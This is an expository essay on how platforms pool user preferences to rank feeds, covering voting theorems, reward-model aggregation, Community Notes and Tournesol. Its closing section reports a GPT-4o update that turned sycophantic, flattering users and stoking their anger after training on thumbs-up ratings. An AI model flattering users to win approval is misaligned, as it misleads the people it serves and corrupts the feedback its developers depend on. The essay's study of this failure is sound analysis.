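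Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid all such problems. His theorem covers procedures that combine people's rankings of the options, with ties allowed, into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version, which states that with more than two options and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all of the following conditions.

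- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, it ranks $x$ above $y$.
- There is no dictator, that is, no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others prefer.
- The collective order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person orders $x$ and $y$, and not on anyone's view of a third option.

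Pairwise majority violates the condition about cycles, and the Borda count violates the last condition, which is the most disputed of the five. If users rank a third objective between two others, that ranking may well provide useful information about how far apart they think the two are.

### Exaggeration

People may also misreport their preferences to get a better result. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who thinks an item deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to give it 6 each. If he rates it honestly, the mean is 5, but he can bring it down to 4, closer to what he wants, by claiming 0. The median is 6 in both cases, so exaggerating wouldn't help him if the median were used instead.

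This protection applies to setting a single number, but not to choosing the item with the highest median. In the table of five users, the photograph has the highest median, but user 3 prefers the repair guide. If user 3 reports a rating of 0 for the photograph instead of their true 6, the photograph's median falls to 0 and the guide wins.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem is general. Their result covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one person is a dictator or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Gibbard's version also covers ratings and other kinds of ballot, and shows that without a dictator, some people's best answer will sometimes depend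 on what others answer.

A single user among millions would rarely know enough about everyone else's answers to exploit this. Conitzer and colleagues accept that this ignorance weakens the incentive, but warn against relying on it. An organised group is in a much better position to exploit it than one user.

### Ranking problems that escape the theorems

Both theorems apply only when there are at least three options. If users only have to choose between a chronological and a ranked default, a majority vote works and nobody gains by lying, though someone still has to pick the two options.

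The problem can also be avoided when users are choosing only one number. Meta's formula for stated preferences had a weight, $\alpha$, that set how much a user's requests counted relative to engagement. Suppose five people think the default $\alpha$ should be 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and each likes a setting less the further it is in either direction from their favourite. The median, 0.5, then beats every other setting in a majority vote, and the person who wants 0.9 can't raise it by asking for 1. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median wins for any odd number of voters with such preferences. For an even number, the operator can add a fixed "phantom" vote. But a real value function may have hundreds of weights, and the example with three sliders shows what can happen when an operator takes the median of each weight separately.

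A feed also has room for more than one winner, which is an advantage over an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each option a probability instead of picking one option. It chooses the probabilities so that no other set would be preferred on average, counting the margin of victory between each pair of options. For the 23 users, the margins are 1 for informative over entertaining, 3 for entertaining over friends and 7 for friends over informative. The resulting probabilities are 7/11 for entertaining, 3/11 for informative and 1/11 for friends.

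In a feed of 35 posts, that would be about 22 entertaining ones, 10 informative ones and 3 from friends. This seems a reasonable way to handle a disagreement with no majority winner, although users ranked the three objectives and never said what they thought of a mixture. It also differs greatly from the result of the Borda count, which put friends first.

### Whether one person's 4 equals another's

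Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, but operators usually collect ratings, which contain more information. An operator can average ratings without risking a cycle. But the average is meaningful only if different people's ratings are comparable. Arrow thought they were not: "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another.

Suppose Lena gives 5 to posts she likes and 4 to posts she doesn't, while Omar gives 5 and 1. If Lena likes only post X and Omar likes only post Y, Y wins with an average of 4.5 to X's 3. The ratings can't show whether Omar cares more or just uses more of the scale. An operator could rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, which would produce a tie. But this assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, so it gives someone who barely cares about the feed as much influence as someone it makes miserable.

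Item-level surveys make differences in how generously people rate a bigger problem, because different people rate different posts. If Lena and Omar both rated every post, Lena's habit of giving high marks would raise every post's score equally and leave the order unchanged. But if Lena is surveyed only about post X and Omar only about post Y, her habit raises X's score relative to Y's.

Even when users' ratings are comparable, an operator has to decide how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an item worth 2 to everyone with an item worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding people's values gives equal totals, but an operator that multiplies them would choose the item everyone values equally, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

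Asking people to compare posts avoids the problem of rating scales but doesn't record how strongly they feel. If half of users prefer X to Y, users may be nearly indifferent or strongly divided, and one comparison from each person can't distinguish these cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to do so under fairly mild conditions. An operator may therefore learn more by asking each user for a second comparison than by doubling the number of users.

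### What a model learns from pooled comparisons

An operator that trains one model on many people's comparisons is using a voting rule, even if nobody chose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this rule is the Borda count. They studied language models, whose developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict the choices, but the proof applies to any items.

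The model gives each item $a$ a score $r(a)$. It predicts that a person will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so a larger gap in scores means a more confident prediction. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the data as well as possible. At that point, each item's average predicted chance of winning matches its actual average:

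$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$

The left side is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against a randomly chosen item, which is its Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. The right side rises whenever $r(a)$ rises, so an item with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for students from poor families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20 per cent gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units per user. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer without the information, so a model trained on comparisons learns to leave it out. A model trained on ratings by ordinary least-squares regression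 would learn the average instead and keep the information, if the ratings were comparable.

This happens because the model has no information about who is answering. A personalised ranking model has some information about each user, so it can predict different answers for different people. The Borda result then applies only to differences its data doesn't capture. The result matters most for parts of a system that all users share, such as a single quality score for each post. Sometimes designers choose the Borda rule deliberately. *Bonsai* (2025) uses a weighted Borda count within a single user's feed, where the "voters" are relevance, recency and popularity, and the user sets the weight of each.

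The Borda count tends to favour items that few people object to. Halpern and colleagues note the standard complaint that it ranks bland items above distinctive ones that some people love and others hate, but this may be an improvement on a platform with a lot of provocative content.

A more serious weakness for feeds is sensitivity to near-copies. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer post X to post Y, so X wins. Someone then adds a blurry copy of Y, which everyone ranks just below the original. X still gets 60 per cent of the possible points, but Y now gets 70 per cent and wins, because every user ranks it above its copy. This happens even though no user has changed their opinion of X or Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to posts with many similar posts, but someone has to define which posts count as similar.

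The proof also assumes that the model can give every item any score. Real models calculate scores from shared features, and Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can rank $y$ above $x$ even when everyone prefers $x$. Standard voting rules avoid this failure.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should replace this hidden aggregation with an explicit step. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the possible answers, a specified voting rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the model on the result. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how any individual would rate an answer, uses it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the population, and combines them using a rule chosen in advance.

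Platforms could adopt the second proposal fairly easily, since a survey prediction model already estimates each user's answer. To set a shared quality score or compare two defaults, the operator could predict the answers of a sample that properly represents light users, then combine them using the median or another published rule. But the predictions are often weak, and they may be weakest for light users.

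Conitzer and colleagues expect an explicit rule for combining preferences to be fairer, draw on more knowledge and win more acceptance. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't test these expectations. The strongest argument for an explicit rule doesn't depend on experiments, because an operator that pools preferences will use some rule anyway, and people can object to it only if they know what it is. Conitzer and colleagues also question whether everyone always needs the same result. A group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up, and a platform could likewise give different groups different defaults.

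### Platforms that users would rather nobody had

Aggregation rules depend on the operator having asked people the right question. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that people can answer very differently depending on whether they are asked about their own use of a platform or everyone's.

Researchers ran experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, assuming the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants to deactivate, themselves included. The answers had real consequences because the researchers would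 draw an amount at random and carry out the deal if a student's answers implied that the student would accept it. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students.

| Active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
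| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user in this group. But that compares using TikTok with being the only person who doesn't. Bursztyn and colleagues write $u(1,X)$ for the value of using the platform when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ for the value of staying off it. A world without the platform has value zero. The answers then give

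$u(1,X) - u(0,X) = 55, \quad u(1,X) = -24$

and so $u(0,X) = -79$. The average user is $24 worse off with TikTok than without it, but would be $79 worse off as the one person left out. Using it is a sensible choice for each person, and together those choices produce a result that most of them would pay to undo.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that the most common reason people gave for staying on a platform they wished away was fear of missing out. Among participants who didn't use the platforms, 83 per cent would pay to have TikTok switched off and 56 per cent would pay to have Instagram switched off. Only 5 per cent of respondents preferred a world without map apps, so the method doesn't simply pick up a dislike of technology. According to follow-up work described in UNSW's *how do social media platforms trap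 users in networks* (2026), the trap forms when influencers, or popular people on a campus, join first, and people who dislike the platform follow once staying away harms them too much socially.

The exact shares are uncertain because only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually keen to quit. The wording of the question also matters. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown on their campus, only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

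Nobody has run the same experiment on ranking rules, but the logic could easily apply to them. A user might want to see the day's big quarrel because all her friends will be talking about it, but still prefer that nobody's feed promoted it. An item-level survey would record only that she wants to see the post. If most users felt the same way, no rule for combining their answers would reveal it. To find out, an operator would also have to ask users what everyone's feed should show.

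### Asking a panel

An operator could put such questions to a representative panel instead of asking everyone. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing the panel by the methods used for citizens' assemblies, where organisers select members by lot so that the group resembles the population. People could also elect representatives or delegate their votes.

A panel solves the problem of activity weighting because a person who sees 10 posts a day is as likely to be chosen as one who sees 200. It can also include people who don't use the platform, whom engagement data and user surveys both miss. If every member rates the same posts, a generous rater no longer gives some posts an advantage over others. Members also have time to hear arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a single scale, like the one for $\alpha$,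 on which majority voting works.

A panel doesn't have to be large. If 1,000 randomly chosen people vote on a default and opinion is evenly split, the result will usually be within about three percentage points of a vote by the whole population. A sample of ten million volunteers can be much less accurate, because collecting more answers from heavy users doesn't make the sample more representative. But panels can be skewed too, because people can decline the invitation, and those who accept may have more time or stronger opinions than those who don't.

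A panel can't judge every post on a large platform, so it is better suited to choosing weights and rules. It could also rate a sample of posts to train a model that predicts the panel's judgement of the rest, but that model would have all the weaknesses of other survey prediction models. Each member also has far more influence than an ordinary user, so anyone who wants to change the result has fewer people to persuade or bribe.

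A random panel can easily miss a small group. If 2 per cent of people depend on a platform for something that others find tedious, such as captions or news in a minority language, a random panel of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but only if they know that it exists and that the decision affects it.

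## Systems that rank by pooled user judgements

A panel is too small to judge posts individually, but a large group of volunteers can do so for part of a platform. Community Notes on X uses volunteers' ratings to decide which short corrections appear under posts. Tournesol, a non-profit project, uses volunteers' comparisons to recommend YouTube videos. Both have had to deal with biased raters, sparse ratings and organised groups, so an operator that wanted to rank a feed this way could learn from them.

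### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. A contributor writes a note that adds context to a misleading post, and other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows the note to everyone only if it earns Helpful status.

At first X picked the notes with the most helpful ratings, and contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side. In March 2022 X switched to bridging, which ranks a note higher when people who usually disagree with one another both approve of it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) finds that contributors' ratings became less polarised after the change, which X had announced to them in a banner.

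The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $i$ gives note $j$ with a formula that Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write as

$\hat{r}_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_i \delta_j$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept $\alpha_i$ is higher for generous raters. The factors $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_j$ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, a method called matrix factorisation. The resulting scale closely matches left and right in politics, although its meaning isn't specified in advance. The note intercept $\beta_j$ is the approval that the other terms don't explain. In X's main model, a note normally needs a $\beta_j$ of at least 0.40 to become Helpful.

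Suppose that $\mu = 0.3$, all raters are equally generous, and 80 of them are at +1 on the scale and 20 at −1.

| | "Helpful" from the 80 | "Helpful" from the 20 | Overall approval | $\delta_j$ | $\beta_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80% | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Bridging note | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

For the partisan note, $0.3 + \beta + \delta$ must equal 0.95 and $0.3 + \beta - \delta$ must equal 0.20, so $\beta = 0.275$. The bridging note passes the threshold and the partisan note doesn't, although more raters approved of the partisan note. The 20 raters on the smaller side together have as much influence on $\beta$ as the 80 on the larger. If another 1,000 people from the larger side rated the partisan note and 95 per cent of them approved, its overall approval would rise to 94 per cent but its $\beta$ would not change.

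The real calculation also pulls every intercept towards zero. With the other terms held fixed, and with $d_{ij}$ for what is left of a rating after subtracting them, the estimate is

$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i d_{ij}}{n_j + \lambda}$

where $n_j$ is the number of ratings and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. If the $d_{ij}$ average 0.45 and $\lambda$ is 2 (an invented value), ten ratings give a score of 0.375 and the note needs sixteen to reach 0.40. A good note can therefore fail because too few people saw it. In practice a note needs about ten ratings, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues run the programme at X.

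The formula models only one line of disagreement. Goyal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a single dimension explains over 83 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But if contributors split along another line, such as religion or region, the formula treats the split as noise, and whichever group has more people taking part will tend to win. X has added separate models for some topics, which may help.

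### Coverage and delay

Notes that pass this test seem to be accurate and to reduce reposting. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which 97 per cent of the Helpful notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were rated entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

Most proposed notes never reach Helpful status. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews four years of research on the programme. One study it covers found that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never got a Helpful one. Another report found that 74 per cent of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. A further study found that accurate notes do worse on more polarising subjects, as one would expect from a rule that measures agreement, since a true statement that one side refuses to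 accept has a low $\beta$.

The notes that do appear are late. Mohammadi and colleagues report average delays of 15 hours in one study and 24 in another, and by 15 hours a post has typically reached 80 per cent of its audience. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, gives a median delay of more than 15 hours. ISD also suspects that more coverage would reduce trust in the programme, because the extra notes would be the controversial ones.

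X deliberately adds to the delay by holding every note back for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies, and for up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that it will lose its Helpful status. In 2026 X began testing early previews of notes that get good early ratings from both sides.

### When software writes the notes

In September 2025 X let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. By February 2026, AI was writing about 22.9 per cent of Helpful notes, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*. By June, one AI writer, built by X's sister company, was producing 52 per cent of Helpful notes. The daily number of Helpful notes rose 86 per cent in the first year. X has also introduced notes that an AI drafts on request and contributors then improve, as Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes.

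Human contributors still do all the rating, and they have rated the AI notes favourably. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes, though the gap was smallest on the right. However, 13 per cent of the AI notes became Helpful, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, so the pull towards zero lowered their scores more. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

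If notes are easy to write, the scarce resource is people's willingness to rate them. X's arrangements for AI writers are mostly meant to conserve ratings. An AI writer may submit 50 notes a day if the share of its notes that succeed, minus the share contributors reject, is 10 per cent, and 500 a day if it is 20 per cent. The largest AI writer skips posts that too few people will see and deletes its own notes when early ratings are bad. It uses 22 per cent of all ratings and produces 52 per cent of Helpful notes. Some of this saving comes from leaving obscure posts without notes.

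Contributors decide which notes appear, but they now choose from a list written largely by the operator's side. They still have real power, since they reject most of the notes.

### How Tournesol limits each contributor

Tournesol's contributors compare two YouTube videos and judge which one it should recommend more, and by how much. They can also compare the videos on separate criteria of quality, and people who use the recommendations can change how much each criterion counts. In the founding paper, *Tournesol* (2021), a single calculation produced both the individual scores and the shared scores. *Solidago* (2022) describes a later design that splits this calculation into steps.

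The software first turns each contributor's comparisons into that contributor's own scores. If Ana puts a lecture well above a news clip and the clip slightly above a prank, her scores will also place the lecture well above the prank, even though she never compared the two.

Tournesol then has to put different people's scores on one scale, the problem that Lena and Omar's ratings raised earlier. Suppose Ana scores the lecture 2 and the clip 1, while Ben scores them 6 and 2. Ben's gap is four times as wide, so multiplying Ana's scores by 4 and subtracting 2 makes them match his. The same conversion turns her score of 3 for a documentary Ben has never seen into 10. Tournesol makes such comparisons between many contributors and uses a robust middle value, so that one person with absurd scores can't distort everyone else's scale. The method needs contributors to have videos in common, and like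 any rescaling, it assumes that the same gap matters equally to everyone.

Finally, the software combines the rescaled scores for each video. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) analyses a modified median for this purpose. The shared score is the number $m$ that minimises

$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_n w_n \, |m - x_n|$

where $x_n$ is contributor $n$'s score for the video, $w_n$ is that contributor's voting weight, and $L$ limits everyone's influence. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, as in Community Notes, and the effect is that adding one contributor can never move the score by more than $L \times w_n$.

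With $L = 1$ and weights of 1, a video that three people rate 10 gets a shared score of only 3, and it needs ten such ratings to reach 10. An ordinary median or mean would let the first voter alone set the score. Suppose 20 people have rated a video 10 and a hostile group then rates it −10. The first ten attackers don't change the score. Each one after that lowers it by one point, so fifteen attackers bring it down to 5, even if they rate the video −1,000 instead.

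Since extreme scores don't help, an attacker's best option is to create more accounts. To counter this, *Solidago* gives each account a trust score, which depends partly on other contributors vouching for it, and gives untrusted accounts little weight. This disadvantages honest newcomers who know nobody in the project.

Tournesol also lets contributors influence the scores of only those videos they have explicitly compared, a precaution that is more of a problem for ranking a feed because it reduces coverage. Software could guess how a contributor would have scored thousands of other videos, but *Solidago* warns that the usual techniques for doing this offer little security against manipulation.

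If 10,000 volunteers each made 20 pairwise comparisons, they would produce 200,000 comparisons, enough for the project to score 20,000 videos at 20 appearances per video. That is a respectable library of lectures and documentaries, which stay useful for years, but it's a tiny part of YouTube. This approach would also be nearly useless for posts that are a few hours old.

### Who takes part

Contributors to Community Notes must have been active on X for six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. They start by rating notes and can write their own only after their rating score reaches 5. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. This keeps out careless raters, but it also encourages contributors to guess the consensus, and those with unusual views will take longer to qualify to write notes.

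Participation is uneven. Goyal and colleagues analysed 45 million ratings by 412,381 people over six months of 2024. The 14,935 people who gave 500 or more ratings were under 4 per cent of raters but gave at least 16 per cent of the ratings, and probably much more. Each person counts only once on each note, so very active raters gain influence mainly by rating more notes.

Bridging can balance the opinions of those who rate a note, but it can't ensure that a note gets written. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors are harder on posts by political opponents, so partisanship affects which posts get notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, points out that bridging doesn't correct these biases of omission. The omissions are likely to be greatest where there are few contributors. Meta now runs a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.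 Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has advised it to look at conditions in each country before expanding abroad, including repression and whether enough people would contribute.

### Attacks and what the defences cost

Columbia Journalism Review describes an organised attempt to remove a note. An account called Shadow of Ezra had posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note correcting it gained Helpful status within about three hours. The account asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Other contributors may have marked it down for their own reasons, but researchers found at least twenty more such appeals on this channel and one other.

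The earlier example shows how few raters it can take to sink a note. The bridging note had a $\beta$ of 0.45, with approval from 15 of the 20 raters on the smaller side. If four more people on that side rate it not helpful, approval there falls to 62.5 per cent and $\beta$ drops to about 0.39, just below the threshold. It would take thirteen on the larger side to do the same. Giving both sides equal influence protects the smaller side from the majority, but it also gives each rater on the smaller side more weight, so an attack there needs fewer people. Promoting a bad note is harder because it needs approval from both sides. In a simulation study included in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, a small fraction of bad raters could likewise keep helpful notes from appearing.

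X has added several defences. In May 2025 it extended its checks for contributors who choose suspiciously similar posts to rate, as BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports. Such checks could reduce the influence of people in small communities, who also tend to rate the same posts, but for innocent reasons. The delays before a note appears are also a defence, because the model behind them looks for sudden bursts of ratings, but they hold notes back when speed matters most.

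A newer check compares a note's score with its score among randomly sampled raters. An organised group can't choose to be in the sample, which makes this the part of Community Notes most like a citizens' panel. But the check needs enough sampled raters to respond, which may take a while for a note on a little-read post.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings, after allowing for ideology, match the note scores that everyone's ratings produce. In simulated attacks, groups of up to 80 like-minded raters marked down good notes from the other side, and the method reduced the movement in the notes' scores by 8 to 39 per cent. It also needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to get equally close to its own later estimates, so it might save time. The drawback is that it weakens minority voices, because a rater who sees something that most people on both sides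 miss will look unreliable and lose influence on the next note as well.

### Bridging, "intelligence" and engagement compared

Community Notes applies bridging to notes. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with Americans that tested bridging on posts. The same researchers presented the experiment again in an expanded paper in April 2026. In the first stage, 497 people voted up, voted down or passed on 72 short posts that argued for or against six claims. Three claims were matters of opinion, such as whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

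In the second stage, 995 new people stated their beliefs about each claim, saw three of the twelve posts about it, and stated their beliefs again. Each person got posts from one of five rules:

- Random choice.
- Plain engagement, which picks the posts with the most votes, up and down together.
- Personalised engagement, which picks the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
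- Bridging, which picks the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- "Intelligence", which picks posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side passed over, in the hope of showing people inconvenient facts.

Burton and colleagues then drew many random groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. The table gives the chance, averaged over three claims, that a group under the named rule did better than one under the rule in the left-hand column. A figure of 50 per cent means no difference.

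| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | "Intelligence": more accurate group average | "Intelligence": more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random choice | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| "Intelligence" | 33% | – | – |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement, the rule most like a real feed, but less than picking posts at random. "Intelligence" ranking did well against everything except plain engagement, which beat it easily. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports "partial support" for both approaches. This is a weak endorsement, because the team had decided in advance that a rule needed to beat only one of its rivals to earn that description.

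Readers whose posts were ranked by personalised engagement gave them the most upvotes and found them the most insightful, but ended up less accurate and further apart than readers under any other rule. If this holds for real feeds, asking people whether a post was insightful would not reveal these harms.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because each condition had only about 200 people and each average covers three claims whose results varied a lot.

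The bridging rule was also cruder than the one in Community Notes. It ranked posts by the balance of upvotes between the two sides, regardless of their number, so a post with three upvotes from each side would beat one with 100 from liberals and 90 from conservatives. Its loss to random choice may be due more to this particular rule than to bridging in general.

### From notes to a whole feed

An operator ranking a feed by pooled judgements would have to decide how to rank posts that nobody has rated. The notes that Goyal and colleagues studied had about 120 ratings each on average, and X can keep a note hidden until it has enough. But a feed has to rank thousands of candidate posts the moment somebody opens the app, and most of them will have no ratings. The operator's rule for unrated posts would therefore determine most of the feed.

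Likes could stand in for ratings, which would solve much of the supply problem because users give them without being asked. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have built measures of how diverse a post's audience is. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments which drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than others. Researchers have also tested bridging on live feeds through a browser extension. But likes are still a form of engagement, and both sides may like a post just because it shows a kitten. An operator could instead apply the formula to predicted survey answers, which are closer to what users want, though the predictions are often weak, according to the platforms' own figures.

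Bridging is also less suited to much of a feed than it is to notes. Everyone who sees a post sees the same note under it, so contributors need a common verdict, but feeds can differ from user to user. A post in a minority language, or an announcement of a union meeting, may be exactly what its readers want and of no interest to anyone else. A feed that relied mainly on cross-group approval would rank it low.

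Manipulation would also get worse, because a place in the feed is worth money and votes, and far more people would try to steer the ratings than do for a note that affects one post. The defences that X and Tournesol use would be hard to apply to a feed, because they work by delaying decisions, ignoring untrusted accounts or withholding a judgement when the evidence is weak.

Pooled judgements look more promising for the parts of a platform that users share. Ordering the replies under a popular post is a good use, because everyone reads the same replies and enough people see them to produce ratings quickly. An operator could also require some cross-group approval before recommending a political post to people who don't follow its author, and leave posts from followed accounts alone. It could add well-regarded videos from a library like Tournesol's to the candidate pool and let each user's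 own ranking decide whether they appear. Even these uses depend on people staying on the platform. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, sees "little value" in an algorithm that improves discussion in theory "if users just leave the platform".

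## How optimising for users' approval changes what they approve

An operator that wants to keep its users might rank posts by how satisfied users say they are. A survey can measure satisfaction well while the operator ranks by something else, because nobody has yet chosen or made posts to get good survey answers. Once the operator ranks by the answers, its software selects posts that are likely to get good ones, and people have a reason to make such posts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

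Ranking posts by how users are predicted to rate them in a survey can go wrong in three ways. The ranking system can select posts whose approval its model overestimates. Creators can learn to make posts that get better survey answers without being any better. And the system can change users so that they approve of whatever is easy to supply. Better predictions would reduce the overestimates, but they would not stop creators from adapting and could make it easier to change users.

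### Selecting the posts that the model overrates

Suppose a survey model scores 1,000 candidate posts. It predicts satisfaction of about 60 per cent for 900 ordinary posts and about 80 per cent for 100 personality quizzes, but users would actually be satisfied with 62 per cent of both kinds. The average prediction is right, so comparing average predicted and actual satisfaction on a random sample of posts would not reveal the error. But if the operator shows users the 35 highest-scoring posts, they will all be quizzes. The operator will expect about 80 per cent satisfaction and get 62, the same as if it had picked posts at random.

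A larger candidate pool makes this worse. If the system draws $N$ posts at random and shows the one with the highest score, the user sees a quiz with probability $1 - 0.9^N$. That is 10 per cent with one candidate, 65 per cent with ten and 99.5 per cent with fifty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for answers from language models, and the formula holds for any choice of the best-scoring candidate from a random batch without ties:

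$E_N[g] - E_1[g] = N \, \mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$

Here $g$ is any trait, such as being a quiz, and $U$ is the share of all candidates that score no higher than a given candidate. Selection increases any trait that is more common among candidates with the very highest scores, whether or not anyone wanted more of it.

An operator can correct most overestimates by surveying users about the posts that the new ranking shows them and retraining the model on their answers. After enough answers about quizzes, the model will lower its predicted approval for them to 62 per cent. This works only if users notice what is wrong with a post. If they would give a quiz the top rating without benefiting from it, the model's high prediction is accurate and retraining won't lower it.

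### Creators who make what scores well

Creators can produce that kind of post deliberately. Suppose a creator has ten hours to spend on each video. Spending $q$ hours on substance gives viewers $10\sqrt{q}$ units of value, which their survey answers reflect. Spending $g$ hours on touches that only win good answers, such as a stirring ending that tells viewers how much they have learned, adds to the score but not to the value:

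$\text{score} = 10\sqrt{q} + 5\sqrt{g}, \quad q + g = 10$

Before the operator ranks by the survey, creators have no reason to add such touches. They spend all ten hours on substance, and score and value are both 31.6. A study at this stage would find that the survey measures value perfectly. Once the score determines who gets an audience, creators do best by spending eight hours on substance and two on touches, which raises the score to 35.4 but lowers the value to 28.3. Creators who still spend all ten hours on substance stay at 31.6 and rank below the others.

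The best evidence that producers adapt in this way comes from other targets. After X gave replies a large weight in its ranking, it had to introduce labels for posts that fish for replies. The largest AI writer on Community Notes protects its success rate partly by avoiding obscure posts. Human creators may adapt more slowly to ranking based on surveys, since they can see their likes but not how viewers are predicted to answer. They can still see which of their videos reach more people and make similar ones.

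### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots are the clearest recent test of approval as a target. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it is both creator and ranking system, and developers can train it directly on users' ratings. The main worry is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when an honest answer would not.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

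OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. As in a value function, the weight given to each signal matters. A ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

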